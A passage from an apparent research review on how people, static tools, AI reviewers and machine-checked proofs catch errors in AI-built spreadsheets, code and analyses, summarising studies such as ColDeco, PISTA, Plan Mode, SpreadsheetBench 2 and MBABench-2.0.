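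Some analysts missed errors even though they concentrated on the data. One went through the original orders for the November question but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should be. The result matched, so the analyst approved it. Another doubted a table of flights until the explanation and code seemed to agree with the data. Both based their expectations on the AI's account, when they needed to base them on the question.

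A quick look at the output can miss errors. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025) describes an earlier study in which someone accepted a summary table because it had the right shape, although its numbers were wrong. O'Brien also interviewed 14 scientists who used AI to write code. They most often checked the code by running it and looking at the output. They were typically confident that they would catch errors, but records of their sessions showed several cases where the AI had introduced behaviour they had not intended.

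Gu and colleagues list the steps of every check but don't report how many errors people found. The analyst noticed a possible problem before reaching a verdict in 28 of the 39 checks of flawed analyses (72 percent) and in 6 of the 13 checks of correct ones (46 percent). The suspected problem may not have been the real one, and some analysts may have gone straight to a verdict, so the 72 percent is not a detection rate. The analysts were also unusually alert because they had just completed a practice task in which the AI made a mistake.

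### Splitting a formula into columns

Gordon and colleagues use "co-audit" to mean checking an AI response with the help of a tool, which may or may not use AI itself. One of their main examples is ColDeco, an Excel add-in that Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues built for people who can't read the code behind a calculated column (*COLDECO*, 2023).

In their example, a user has a table of names and asks for a column of initials. The model writes code that does this:

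```
first letter of First Name
+ first letter of Middle Name
+ first letter of Last Name
```

The code returns nothing for the two of the 11 people who have no middle name. The first few rows still look right, and ColDeco's description of the calculation in words sounds right.

ColDeco helps the user find this in two ways. It first groups the rows by how the calculation behaves, putting rows together when their values have the same simple properties, such as being empty, an error or a positive number. Here it makes one group of nine rows and another of two, and shows an example from each, so the user sees a blank result without scrolling through the table.

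The user can then split the calculation into helper columns. ColDeco separates the last addition, so that one new column holds the first two initials and another holds the last. Splitting the first of these again gives each initial its own column:

| Name | First initial | Middle initial | First two joined | Last initial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Michael Fleming | C | M | CM | F | CMF |
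| William Smith | W | EMPTY | EMPTY | S | EMPTY |

Reading from left to right, the user can see that the missing middle name is where the calculation goes wrong.

Helper columns would also show the separate costs of brick and labour, which the formula for the contractor's whole bid combines in one cell. But if the agent had forgotten to include the second worker, the columns would not show the omission.

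Ferdowsi and colleagues tested ColDeco with 24 people, most of them fairly experienced programmers. Each person checked four AI-written columns, two of which were wrong in a few rows, and had up to seven minutes for each. They had helper columns for half of the tasks, and the descriptions and grouped rows for all of them.

On the correct columns, people gave the right verdict in 43 of 48 attempts. In 48 attempts on the flawed columns, they were right in 20, wrong in 12 and ran out of time in 16. The flawed columns were also more complex, which explains some of the gap. A person who approved every column would have got all the correct ones right, so the 43 right verdicts are weak evidence of how well people checked.

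Helper columns did not clearly improve these results. One flawed column marked television shows as popular or not, using a chain of conditions with a mistake in the last one. Of the 12 people with helper columns, 2 judged it correctly, compared with 7 of the 12 without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Users had to split the calculation four times to reach the mistake, and Ferdowsi and colleagues suspect this overwhelmed them. People with helper columns were less confident about this task, so the columns don't seem to have given them false assurance.

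Participants still rated the helper columns about 4.5 out of 5, and one called them a "show-your-work button". A later paper cites helper columns as improving people's ability to diagnose errors, but this experiment did not find that. Ferdowsi and colleagues expect people to do better with more time. They may be right, since a third of the attempts on flawed columns timed out, but in practice someone reviewing a large workbook may have less than seven minutes per column.

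### Checking an explanation without the code

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) had a model write and run code to analyse 27 weeks of sales and marketing data. Ten marketing and sales professionals then read a plain-English account of the method and results and listed any shortcomings. They never saw the code and had nothing to open or run.

Virk and Liu made the job easier than usual. They corrected the explanations by hand to match what the code did, warned participants at every task that the AI often made mistakes, and paid the three people who did best a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

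Participants still missed most of what was wrong. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and nobody noticed some of the serious ones. For example, when the AI looked for the best level of advertising, it considered only levels that the company had already tried. None of the marketers asked what would happen if the company spent more, though asking that requires no statistics. Like spreadsheet reviewers, participants objected more often to something in the text than to something missing from it.

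In a second survey, 18 other professionals read explanations divided into clearly separated steps. For half of the tasks, they also saw two alternatives to each step. The layout made a large difference to whether readers noticed one flaw, in which the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000.

| What people read | Who noticed that the AI had tested only one price |
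|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Groups this small could differ that much by chance, and separate steps did not help nearly as much with any other flaw. On four of the eight tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws by a wide margin. On others, the alternatives may have distracted people from simpler problems.

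With a live workbook, these readers could also have checked the price by typing $900 into the price cell and seeing whether predicted profit or sales went up. One participant, a chief marketing officer, complained about another task that "we're just supposed to trust the results". But people run such a test only if they think of trying another price, and half of those who read ordinary paragraphs had not noticed that the AI hadn't tried one.

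### Taking part while the agent works

PISTA, the stepwise agent that Sabouri and colleagues built, starts by listing decisions the user may want to make, such as what to do about missing values. At each pause, the user can ask questions or request a change. If a change affects later steps, PISTA rebuilds them in a new branch and keeps the original, so the user can compare the two.

For comparison, they removed these features to make an ordinary agent that edits the sheet directly and then summarises what it did. The 16 participants were aged 21 to 31. Twelve were graduate students and the other four worked in financial analytics. Each participant did one task with each agent, such as calculating revenue from probabilities on another sheet and removing duplicates. Every task had five requirements.

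| Measure | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |

The differences in the last two rows were statistically significant. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the first two rows, which matter most for catching errors.

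With five requirements per task, three percentage points is 0.15 of a requirement. The results also varied so much between people that the true difference is very uncertain. If we treat the two sets of sessions as independent, the margin of error is about 25 points either way, so PISTA could have helped a lot or made the results noticeably worse.

The count of problems is also hard to interpret because it includes problems that the agent pointed out, and because nobody knows how many there were to find. A higher count can go with a lower detection rate. For example, finding 2.12 problems out of 4 is a rate of 53 percent, while finding 1.75 out of 2 is 88 percent.

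The better explanations are more solid evidence. After using PISTA, people could say more about how the agent had done the work and which formulas it had used, which should help anyone who maintains the workbook later. But that doesn't mean they could tell whether the work was right. A contractor could explain that labour is hours times days times wage times benefits and still not notice that the formula leaves out the crew size. Only six of the 16 participants used the feature that shows the formulas.

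Participants also trusted PISTA more, although nearly half of the requirements were still unmet. The participant who felt less need to be thorough saw this as an advantage that would be "a big deal" when rolling out the tool at work. If other users react the same way, they may skip some of the checking that PISTA makes easier.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, rather than better ways to review finished work. Some of the interviews support the value of taking part, with several participants saying that PISTA had drawn their attention to discrepancies they would have missed. But the experiment did not test whether better review tools would work as well, because nobody used such tools to review a finished workbook. A third group could have received the ordinary agent's workbook with a list of its formulas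 and the decisions behind them. If that group had found as many problems as the PISTA users, taking part in decisions as the agent made them would not have been what mattered.

Both agents also produced a spreadsheet, so the study can't show whether a spreadsheet is easier to check than a direct answer.

### Agreeing on a plan first

Users can also guide the agent before it changes anything. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a Plan Mode for Excel in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*. In this mode, the agent asks questions and then proposes up to seven steps. The user can edit the plan, run only part of it or approve it unchanged. Twenty-four people did one task with Plan Mode and a similar one with an agent that started work immediately. They built household budgets or personal schedules, or chose a holiday or a film from a table of data.

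The finished workbooks were similar, but people preferred Plan Mode on nearly every measure, especially when building something new. Fourteen of the 24 participants praised being able to edit or rearrange the plan, but only two edited it directly. Fourteen of the 24 didn't change the first plan at all.

They were much more willing to answer questions, and responded to 88 of the agent's 99. After the agent built the workbook, they spent an average of 1.4 turns refining it, compared with 2.2. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that planning produced workbooks closer to what people wanted. They also warn that people may have let the agent decide what was important. The tasks had no right answers, so it is unclear whether fewer corrections meant better workbooks or less careful checking.

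Clarifying questions could still prevent some of the errors agents make when they misread instructions, such as paying staff a full month's salary twice a month. But this agent asked only when a request seemed ambiguous, and an agent that misreads an instruction may not detect any ambiguity.

The user may not notice the mistake in the plan either. Sabouri and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled people. They also cite a more encouraging result from Tian and colleagues, in which non-experts were more accurate when they could edit plain-English explanations of database queries. Each explanation described only one query, which is much less to read than a plan for a whole workbook.

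### Why people stop checking

A simple rule captures the trade-off between effort and benefit that Vasconcelos and colleagues described in 2023. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the work is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would find the error, *L* is what the error would cost and *C* is the cost of checking.

Suppose the contractor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the bid is wrong and a 60 percent chance that a check would find the error if there is one. Leaving out the second worker would lower the bid by $374.40. The check is then worth 0.1 × 0.6 × $374.40, or about $22. If the contractor's time is worth $40 an hour, a check of up to 34 minutes is worthwhile.

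Live formulas make checking more worthwhile only if they raise *d* or lower *C*, and a workbook with 150,000 nested formulas does neither.

Better agents reduce the incentive to check. If the chance of an error falls from 10 to 2 percent, the same check is worth about $4.50, or less than seven minutes of the contractor's time. The contractor would be right to spend less time checking, but would then find a smaller share of the remaining errors. People can also undervalue a check. A tidy workbook may make *p* seem lower than it is, and someone who isn't responsible for the result may leave out most of *L*.

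Designers can try to make people think even when they would rather not. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such designs reduced overreliance on AI. But Sabouri and colleagues report that people preferred the less demanding systems and performed worse with them.

That experiment and the work by Vasconcelos and colleagues predate agents that build whole workbooks, and none of the newer studies of AI-made spreadsheets repeats either. The newer studies show a different mismatch, between what people like and how well they perform. People preferred Plan Mode to the ordinary agent, although it took them longer (10.4 minutes versus 8.8) and their workbooks were no better. ColDeco's users liked helper columns that didn't measurably help them. Kumar and colleagues also cite an experiment in which controls for steering an AI data analysis made people feel more in control without improving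 their results. People can evidently like a demanding tool if it makes them feel in charge, so a company can't tell which review tool works best by asking its staff which one they prefer.

### The same work in two forms

None of these experiments compared the number of errors caught by people given a direct answer with the number caught by people given the same AI work as code, a formula or a table. Virk and Liu compared three layouts, but all were prose. Gu and colleagues gave everyone the code and the data. Everyone who used ColDeco, PISTA or Plan Mode had a spreadsheet.

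The closest evidence is still the 1996 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, which used a one-page spreadsheet not made by AI. Seeing the formulas did not help people find more errors in it.

A direct test could use the contractor's bid. One group would receive the $998.40 figure with a written explanation, and the other would receive the workbook that produced it. Both would have the job description. The researchers would count how many people in each group noticed the missing worker and how long they took. Some people in each group would have to receive a correct bid instead, because otherwise anyone who rejected every bid would appear to be good at finding errors.

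The choice of error could decide the result. A formula that refers to the price of lava rock instead of the benefits multiplier is easy to trace in a workbook, so testing with that error would favour the group given the workbook. The workbook might not help people notice the missing worker at all, because there is no cell for them to check. A fair test would need both kinds of error, in about the proportions in which agents make them. The written explanation should also be laid out in steps as clearly as the workbook, because in Virk and Liu's survey the layout alone may have raised the share of people who noticed a flaw from half to nearly all.

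It would also need many more participants than the studies of ColDeco, PISTA and Plan Mode, which had between 16 and 24 each. Suppose half the people catch an error in the direct answer and 65 percent catch it in the workbook. If each person checks one bid, researchers would need about 170 people checking a wrong bid in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

Even a large experiment of this kind would measure only the share of errors people catch, because both groups would receive the same errors. To find out which form leaves fewer errors after review, researchers would also have to let a model do each job in both forms and count the mistakes in each version before anyone reviewed it.

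## Checks done by software, AI reviewers and proof checkers

Software can read every formula in a workbook within seconds, or rerun a program thousands of times with different inputs. If a model gives only an answer, software can do little more than solve the problem again and compare the two results. So having models work in code and spreadsheets might make oversight easier mainly by allowing these checks, even if people read the files poorly. The benefit depends on the kind of error. Software is good at finding cells that break a pattern or a stated rule, but it often misses work that is consistent but wrong.

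### Tools that flag suspicious cells

According to Aurigemma and Panko, a commercial inspection of a workbook takes a team of three to five people an average of about 50 hours each. Some writers have therefore suggested replacing inspection with static analysis tools. These programs read a file without testing it and flag cells that look wrong or risky. A person then decides which are errors.

One common method is to look for cells that break a pattern. Suppose column E multiplies price by quantity, with `=C2*D2` in row 2 and `=C3*D3` in row 3. Both formulas multiply the cell two columns to the left by the cell one column to the left. A tool can translate every formula in the column into this relative form and flag any row that differs. It would catch a number typed in among the formulas, which people often overlook.

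A tool can also compare the types of data in a formula. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (Cheng, 2026) gives the example of `="abc"+A15`, which adds text to a cell that may hold a number. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote the formula.

In early tests, some of these tools did about as well as people. In 2001 Nixon and O'Hara tested four tools on a version of a company's spreadsheet with 17 planted errors, and the tools flagged between 27 and 84 percent of them. Nixon both planted the errors and judged whether each tool had revealed them, which may have raised the tools' scores.

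Anderson later ran 11 tools on the spreadsheet that experienced users had inspected, which contained 15 planted errors. The tools flagged 27 percent of the errors on average, and people found 37 percent. The tools did better on some errors and people on others. For a number stored as text, the detection rate was 82 percent for tools and 15 percent for people. For operations in the wrong order, it was 9 percent for tools and 57 percent for people. If a person and a typical tool miss each error independently, the two together would find about 54 percent.

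Aurigemma and Panko then ran a test with natural errors. Five students from a spreadsheet course ran Excel's error checker and a product called Spreadsheet Professional on 44 income forecasts that other students had built. The researchers told them where the 97 errors were and asked whether the software had flagged each one in a way that might help an inspector even slightly. With 97 errors, five students and two programs, there were 970 chances for a useful flag. The students reported five, or about 0.5 percent.

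This percentage slightly understates how well the tools did. All five students ran the same software on the same files, but only one judged any of the flags useful. By that student's standard, the tools made five useful flags, covering about 5 percent of the errors. People who didn't know where the errors were had found more than half of them.

The gap is probably mainly due to Nixon, O'Hara and Anderson planting mostly the kinds of error that the tools are designed to detect. In the natural sample, 84 percent of the errors were planning errors. If someone misunderstands a tax rule and makes the same mistake in both years of a forecast, the two formulas are consistent, so the tools have no broken pattern to flag. The test also left out the tools' maps, which show a workbook's structure as a diagram.

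Powell and his co-authors got a very different result when they audited 50 working spreadsheets. They used maps and two automated tools first, then read the remaining formulas. Reading accounted for only 17.8 percent of the errors they found, and the maps and tools for nearly all the rest. But these are shares of the errors found, and nobody knows how many the audit missed. If the auditors had found 100 errors, 80 of them with the maps and tools, and missed another 100, the maps and tools would have caught only 40 percent of all the errors. The auditors were especially likely to miss planning errors because they had not spoken to the developers.

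Static tools use few enough resources to run on every workbook an AI agent delivers. They can list typed-in numbers on a summary page, cells that show errors, and formulas that differ from their neighbours, all of which have turned up in agents' work. But mistakes in building or delivering the workbook caused only 13 percent of the frontier agents' failures in MBABench-2.0. Even a tool that caught all of these mistakes would miss the misread instructions and poor judgment that caused most of the other failures.

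### AI agents that look for errors

An AI agent can read labels and instructions as well as formulas, so it could in principle notice that a formula is consistent but wrong. *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026) tests this with 100 debugging tasks. Financial experts built correct workbooks from company filings and other business data, then planted errors of ten types, such as double counting, wrong signs and hardcoded values. The workbooks average 21 sheets, and the agent must find and repair the errors without being told their type or location.

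The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, fully repaired 12 percent of the workbooks. GPT-5.2 repaired 8 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7 percent.

A repaired workbook passes only if every cell matches the experts' version, so the 12 percent result is not comparable with the detection rates of human reviewers. A person with a 60 percent chance of finding each of ten errors would find all ten only 0.6 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 also corrected about 50 percent of the cells that needed to change, but that isn't a detection rate either. An average task has 657 such cells, and many presumably depend on others, so one correction can fix hundreds.

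The results varied widely by type of error. For wrong signs, Claude Opus 4.6 got 87 percent of the cells right and GPT-5.2 got 20 percent. For double counting, GPT-5.2 got 57 percent and Claude got 40 percent, so a company could benefit from running both. The hardest type was cells that display an error such as #REF!, where no model got more than about 22 percent right. These errors are easy to see, but to repair one the agent has to work out what the broken formula used to refer to.

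These models date from early 2026, and newer debugging scores are hard to find. Ma, Zhang and colleagues, in *SpreadsheetBench*, keep the official leaderboard, which in June 2026 still listed only the March results. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, a page about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives scores from mid-2026 for the whole benchmark, which also includes building spreadsheets and charts:

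| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 34.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 34.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.4% |

The setup may partly explain the lack of progress. The March models used the benchmark's own tools for reading and editing workbooks, while the newer ones used general coding tools. On 50 tasks, the model GLM-5 scored 15.5 percent with the benchmark's tools, 14.2 percent with Claude Code and 8.7 percent with two other coding tools. The overall scores also can't show whether debugging improved while something else got worse.

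### Checking against a written list

AI reviewers do much better when they have a list of what to look for. In MBABench-2.0, Poeltl and colleagues had an AI judge, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, grade workbooks on 109 criteria. To test the judge, they made two versions of a workbook for each criterion, one that met the criterion and one with a planted violation. The judge graded every version three times. It missed 3.4 percent of the violations and raised a false alarm on 0.3 percent of the clean versions.

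Its mistakes were mostly random. Over three runs, it gave the wrong verdict at least once on 11 of the 218 versions, but more than once on only one of them. Taking the majority verdict would have removed nearly all of its errors.

The judge did less well on real work. In 12 workbooks that agents had built, it missed 11.1 percent of the violations that experts found (about 25 of roughly 220, based on the paper's figures) and raised false alarms on 1.8 percent of the criteria that the workbooks met. The miss rate was triple the rate for planted faults, even though the experts had planted faults that were "not trivially detectable". The exact ratio is uncertain because the test covered only 12 workbooks from four agents.

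The judge's miss rate of 11 percent is still far lower than people's when they search a spreadsheet for errors, but the judge had an easier job. For each criterion it checked for a known kind of violation, and many of the criteria concerned layout and structure. A program, not the judge, checked whether the final answers were right by comparing them with answers the experts had prepared.

Poeltl and colleagues also checked whether a judge favours work by its own model. They had Claude Fable 5.1 regrade 303 workbooks, a third of them made by an agent that used the same model. That agent trailed GPT-6 Astra by 11.3 points under the original judge and by 11.6 under Fable, so Fable showed no sign of favouring its own model's work. Fable also graded slightly more strictly overall. These results ease the concern about bias, but both judges could still miss the same faults.

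### Rules that a reviewer doesn't know

Zietsman (2026) tested AI code reviewers on bugs that break a rule that doesn't appear in the code. The first of three small experiments used textbook bugs, such as a leap-year rule that ignored century years. Claude reviewed each of five short functions five times and found the bug every time.

In the second experiment, each function broke a convention of a particular field, such as insurance or aviation maintenance. Claude found three of the five bugs in every run and a fourth in four of the five runs. It never found the fifth, which was in a function that estimated an interest rate between two known rates by drawing a straight line between them, although the market convention is to work with logarithms. In all five runs, Claude raised an unrelated concern about sorting and said the method was correct.

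At first, the functions mistakenly had short descriptions that stated the conventions, so Claude only had to compare the code with its description. This showed that one sentence in a function's description can be enough of a specification to expose a bug. Zietsman had to remove the conventions before the experiment could measure what the reviewer knew.

The third experiment gave five more functions to four review tools. The table shows how many of five runs found each bug.

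| What the code got wrong | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which diagnosis code may come first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped two limits, giving jets 45 minutes of reserve fuel and piston aircraft 30. In all five runs, Claude said the swapped figures were the correct international rule. A person who relied on that review would have been more confident that the buggy code was correct.

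Newer models may well have learned these rules. But a company's own rules, such as how it splits shared costs between departments, may never have been published. A model can apply such a rule only if someone includes it in the instructions.

### When the author and the reviewer share a gap

If a model mistakenly writes 45 minutes into its code as the reserve fuel a jet needs, a reviewer that makes the same mistake will approve it. A second AI reviewer helps only if it misses different errors from the first.

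Claude and Codex each missed two of the five bugs in the third experiment, or 40 percent. If they had missed bugs independently, both would have missed a given bug 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the time. But they missed the same two, so adding Codex to Claude would have caught nothing more. Adding Gemini would have caught one of the two, the fuel bug, and left the other undetected. We can't estimate from five bugs chosen to be obscure how much AI reviewers' mistakes overlap in ordinary work, but the result shows that a reviewer from another company can miss the same bugs.

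Running the same reviewer again helps when its mistakes vary from run to run, as with the random mistakes of the MBABench-2.0 judge, but not when the model lacks the knowledge, as with the diagnosis rule that all 20 runs missed.

The AI reviewers found most of the field-specific bugs without a specification, using what they knew about the field. Zietsman therefore goes too far in arguing that such review is circular because the reviewer can only check the code against itself. The argument is strongest for decisions that only the user can settle, such as whether 30 percent means a markup or a margin. A specification in prose doesn't necessarily make AI review reliable, either. Zietsman cites work by Jin and Chen, who found that models often misjudged whether code met a written requirement, and that more complex prompts made this worse.

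### What records of AI-to-AI review leave out

Developers already have AI tools review AI-written code on a large scale. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests that AI agents opened between January 2024 and April 2026. At least one AI tool reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8 percent. In most of those, the same product wrote and reviewed the code.

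In public records, the median time to an AI product's first review was 1.2 minutes when a different product had written the code and 4.7 minutes when the same product had. Three of the four products that both write and review code left 58 to 65 percent more comments per pull request on their own code, mainly because a few pull requests received very many comments.

Nobody knows how many bugs were in the code, so a higher number of comments could mean more bugs, closer attention or more noise. The comment counts therefore can't show whether AI tools go easy on their own work. The records identify products but not the models inside them. Two products may use the same model, and one product may use several, so comparing products can't show whether a shared model leads to shared blind spots. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb had no human-written code for comparison, and they couldn't see whether people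 had reviewed the same pull requests.

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that projects accepted 45 percent of the 281 agent-written pull requests that only AI tools had commented on, compared with 68 percent of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The researchers suggest that unhelpful AI comments contributed to the difference. In 60 percent of the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that projects closed without accepting, fewer than a third of the comments raised an important problem.

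The evidence doesn't support that explanation. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't examine the comments on accepted AI-reviewed pull requests, and those comments may have been just as unhelpful. Maintainers may also review the most promising changes themselves and leave the rest to AI tools. A low acceptance rate isn't necessarily bad, because a reviewer that finds serious bugs should lead projects to reject more code.

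### Tests written from a specification

A test doesn't depend on what the reviewer happens to know, provided that its expected result comes from the specification. Zietsman wrote such tests as short scenarios. One for the contractor's wall might be:

```
Given a crew of 2 who work 3 days of 8 hours
And wages of $10 an hour plus 20 percent benefits
Then the labour cost is $576
```

Zietsman's scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments, but whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. That made the task easier than real work, where people have to choose test cases without knowing what has gone wrong. The tests still show that software can catch the diagnosis error every time once somebody has written the rule down.

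It is often hard to find out what a spreadsheet's result should be. A contractor can work out $576 by hand, but working out the 130 answers in a ten-year forecast may take a second workbook. Aurigemma and Panko point out that the number of possible test cases also grows very quickly with the number of inputs. The Wall Task has eleven inputs, so trying just three values for each would take 3¹¹ = 177,147 tests.

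Benchmarks give an idea of how long it takes to prepare correct results. Experts spent more than 1,500 hours on the 321 tasks of *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2*. The 101 tasks of MBABench-2.0, with their grading criteria and AI judge, took about 2,095 hours, or about 21 hours per task. A company that did this for its own tasks would already have the right answers and would not need the agent's workbook.

An agent can build the second workbook much more cheaply. If the two versions disagree, at least one is wrong, and the reviewer knows where to look. But they can also agree because both agents misread the instructions in the same way, as seven agents apparently did with the question about shareholders' money. The check would be more independent if the second agent used a different model and never saw the first workbook.

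A tester can also check how results should change without knowing what they should be. For the wall:

- Doubling the crew should double the labour cost.
- Doubling the wall's length should double the cost of brick but leave the labour cost alone, since the contractor has already fixed the number of days.
- Changing the price of lava rock should not affect the brick bid.

The first test would expose the missing worker, and the last would expose the labour formula that used the price of lava rock instead of the benefits multiplier. A person has to derive the tests from the job description, but software can then run them on any workbook with the same inputs. None of the three would catch an error that changes every result in proportion, such as adding 20 percent profit instead of 30.

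### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics shows how much machines can check when the specification is complete. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

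The 17-million-line proof was too long for anyone to review by reading. At a code inspector's pace of two hours per 100 statements, that would take 340,000 hours, or about 170 years of full-time work. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct on 21 November, after several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes computer checks that confirmed both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines.

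People still have to check that the theorem proved in Lean is the right one. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, has a short statement: if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is not one of the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. A reader has to confirm that the Lean version matches this statement, that its definition of the zeta function is the usual one and that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. If someone carelessly defined a function that is never zero, the statement would be trivially true and proving it would not prove the Riemann hypothesis.

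So the reader has to check only a few definitions instead of 17 million lines. The reader doesn't have to look for errors in the steps, because Lean rejects any proof that contains an invalid step. This holds whether a person or an AI model wrote the steps, and whether or not the reader could have followed them.

A specification would not reduce the reading needed to check the contractor's bid. To be complete, it would have to state that the bid is 1.3 times the sum of the material and labour costs, and how to calculate each, which is nearly the same as the workbook's formulas. A computer could prove that the two match, but somebody would still have to read the specification as carefully as they would have read the workbook, and could overlook the missing worker in either.

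### Tasks with a short specification

Machine checking saves the most effort when a correct result is much easier to describe than to produce. Some office tasks are like this, though a short specification usually leaves something out.

| Task | What software can check | What it would not catch |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicate customers | No customer appears twice, and every original customer is still there | Keeping the wrong address when two records disagree |
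| Copy data to a new file | The rows and totals match the original | Errors that were already in the original |
| Schedule staff | Every shift has enough people, and nobody works two at once | A rule that nobody wrote down |
| Calculate loan payments | Each balance follows from the last, and the final one is zero | The wrong interest rate |
| Rewrite a workbook as a program | Both give the same results for thousands of inputs | Errors in the old workbook |

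The DayMonthYear task in MBABench-2.0 is similar. Poeltl and colleagues explain that the company's value depends on a discount rate, which depends on the company's value. An agent has to start with a guess for the value and recalculate until the result matches the value it put in. An agent that guesses $60 million, calculates $80 million and stops has made an error. Finding the right value takes many rounds, but software can check it with one comparison of the input and output values.

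The same workbook also has to produce financial statements that agree on all 3,653 days. Software can check that in seconds. The check would detect an expense that the agent forgot to deduct from cash, but it would miss a yearly cost that the agent spread evenly over twelve months when the instructions called for a daily amount, because the statements would still agree.

A whole budget, forecast or valuation has no short specification, because its results depend on choices about growth, prices and method. Software can check that the workbook applies those choices consistently, but someone who knows the business has to decide whether they are reasonable. This is easier if the agent lists each choice in its own labelled cell.
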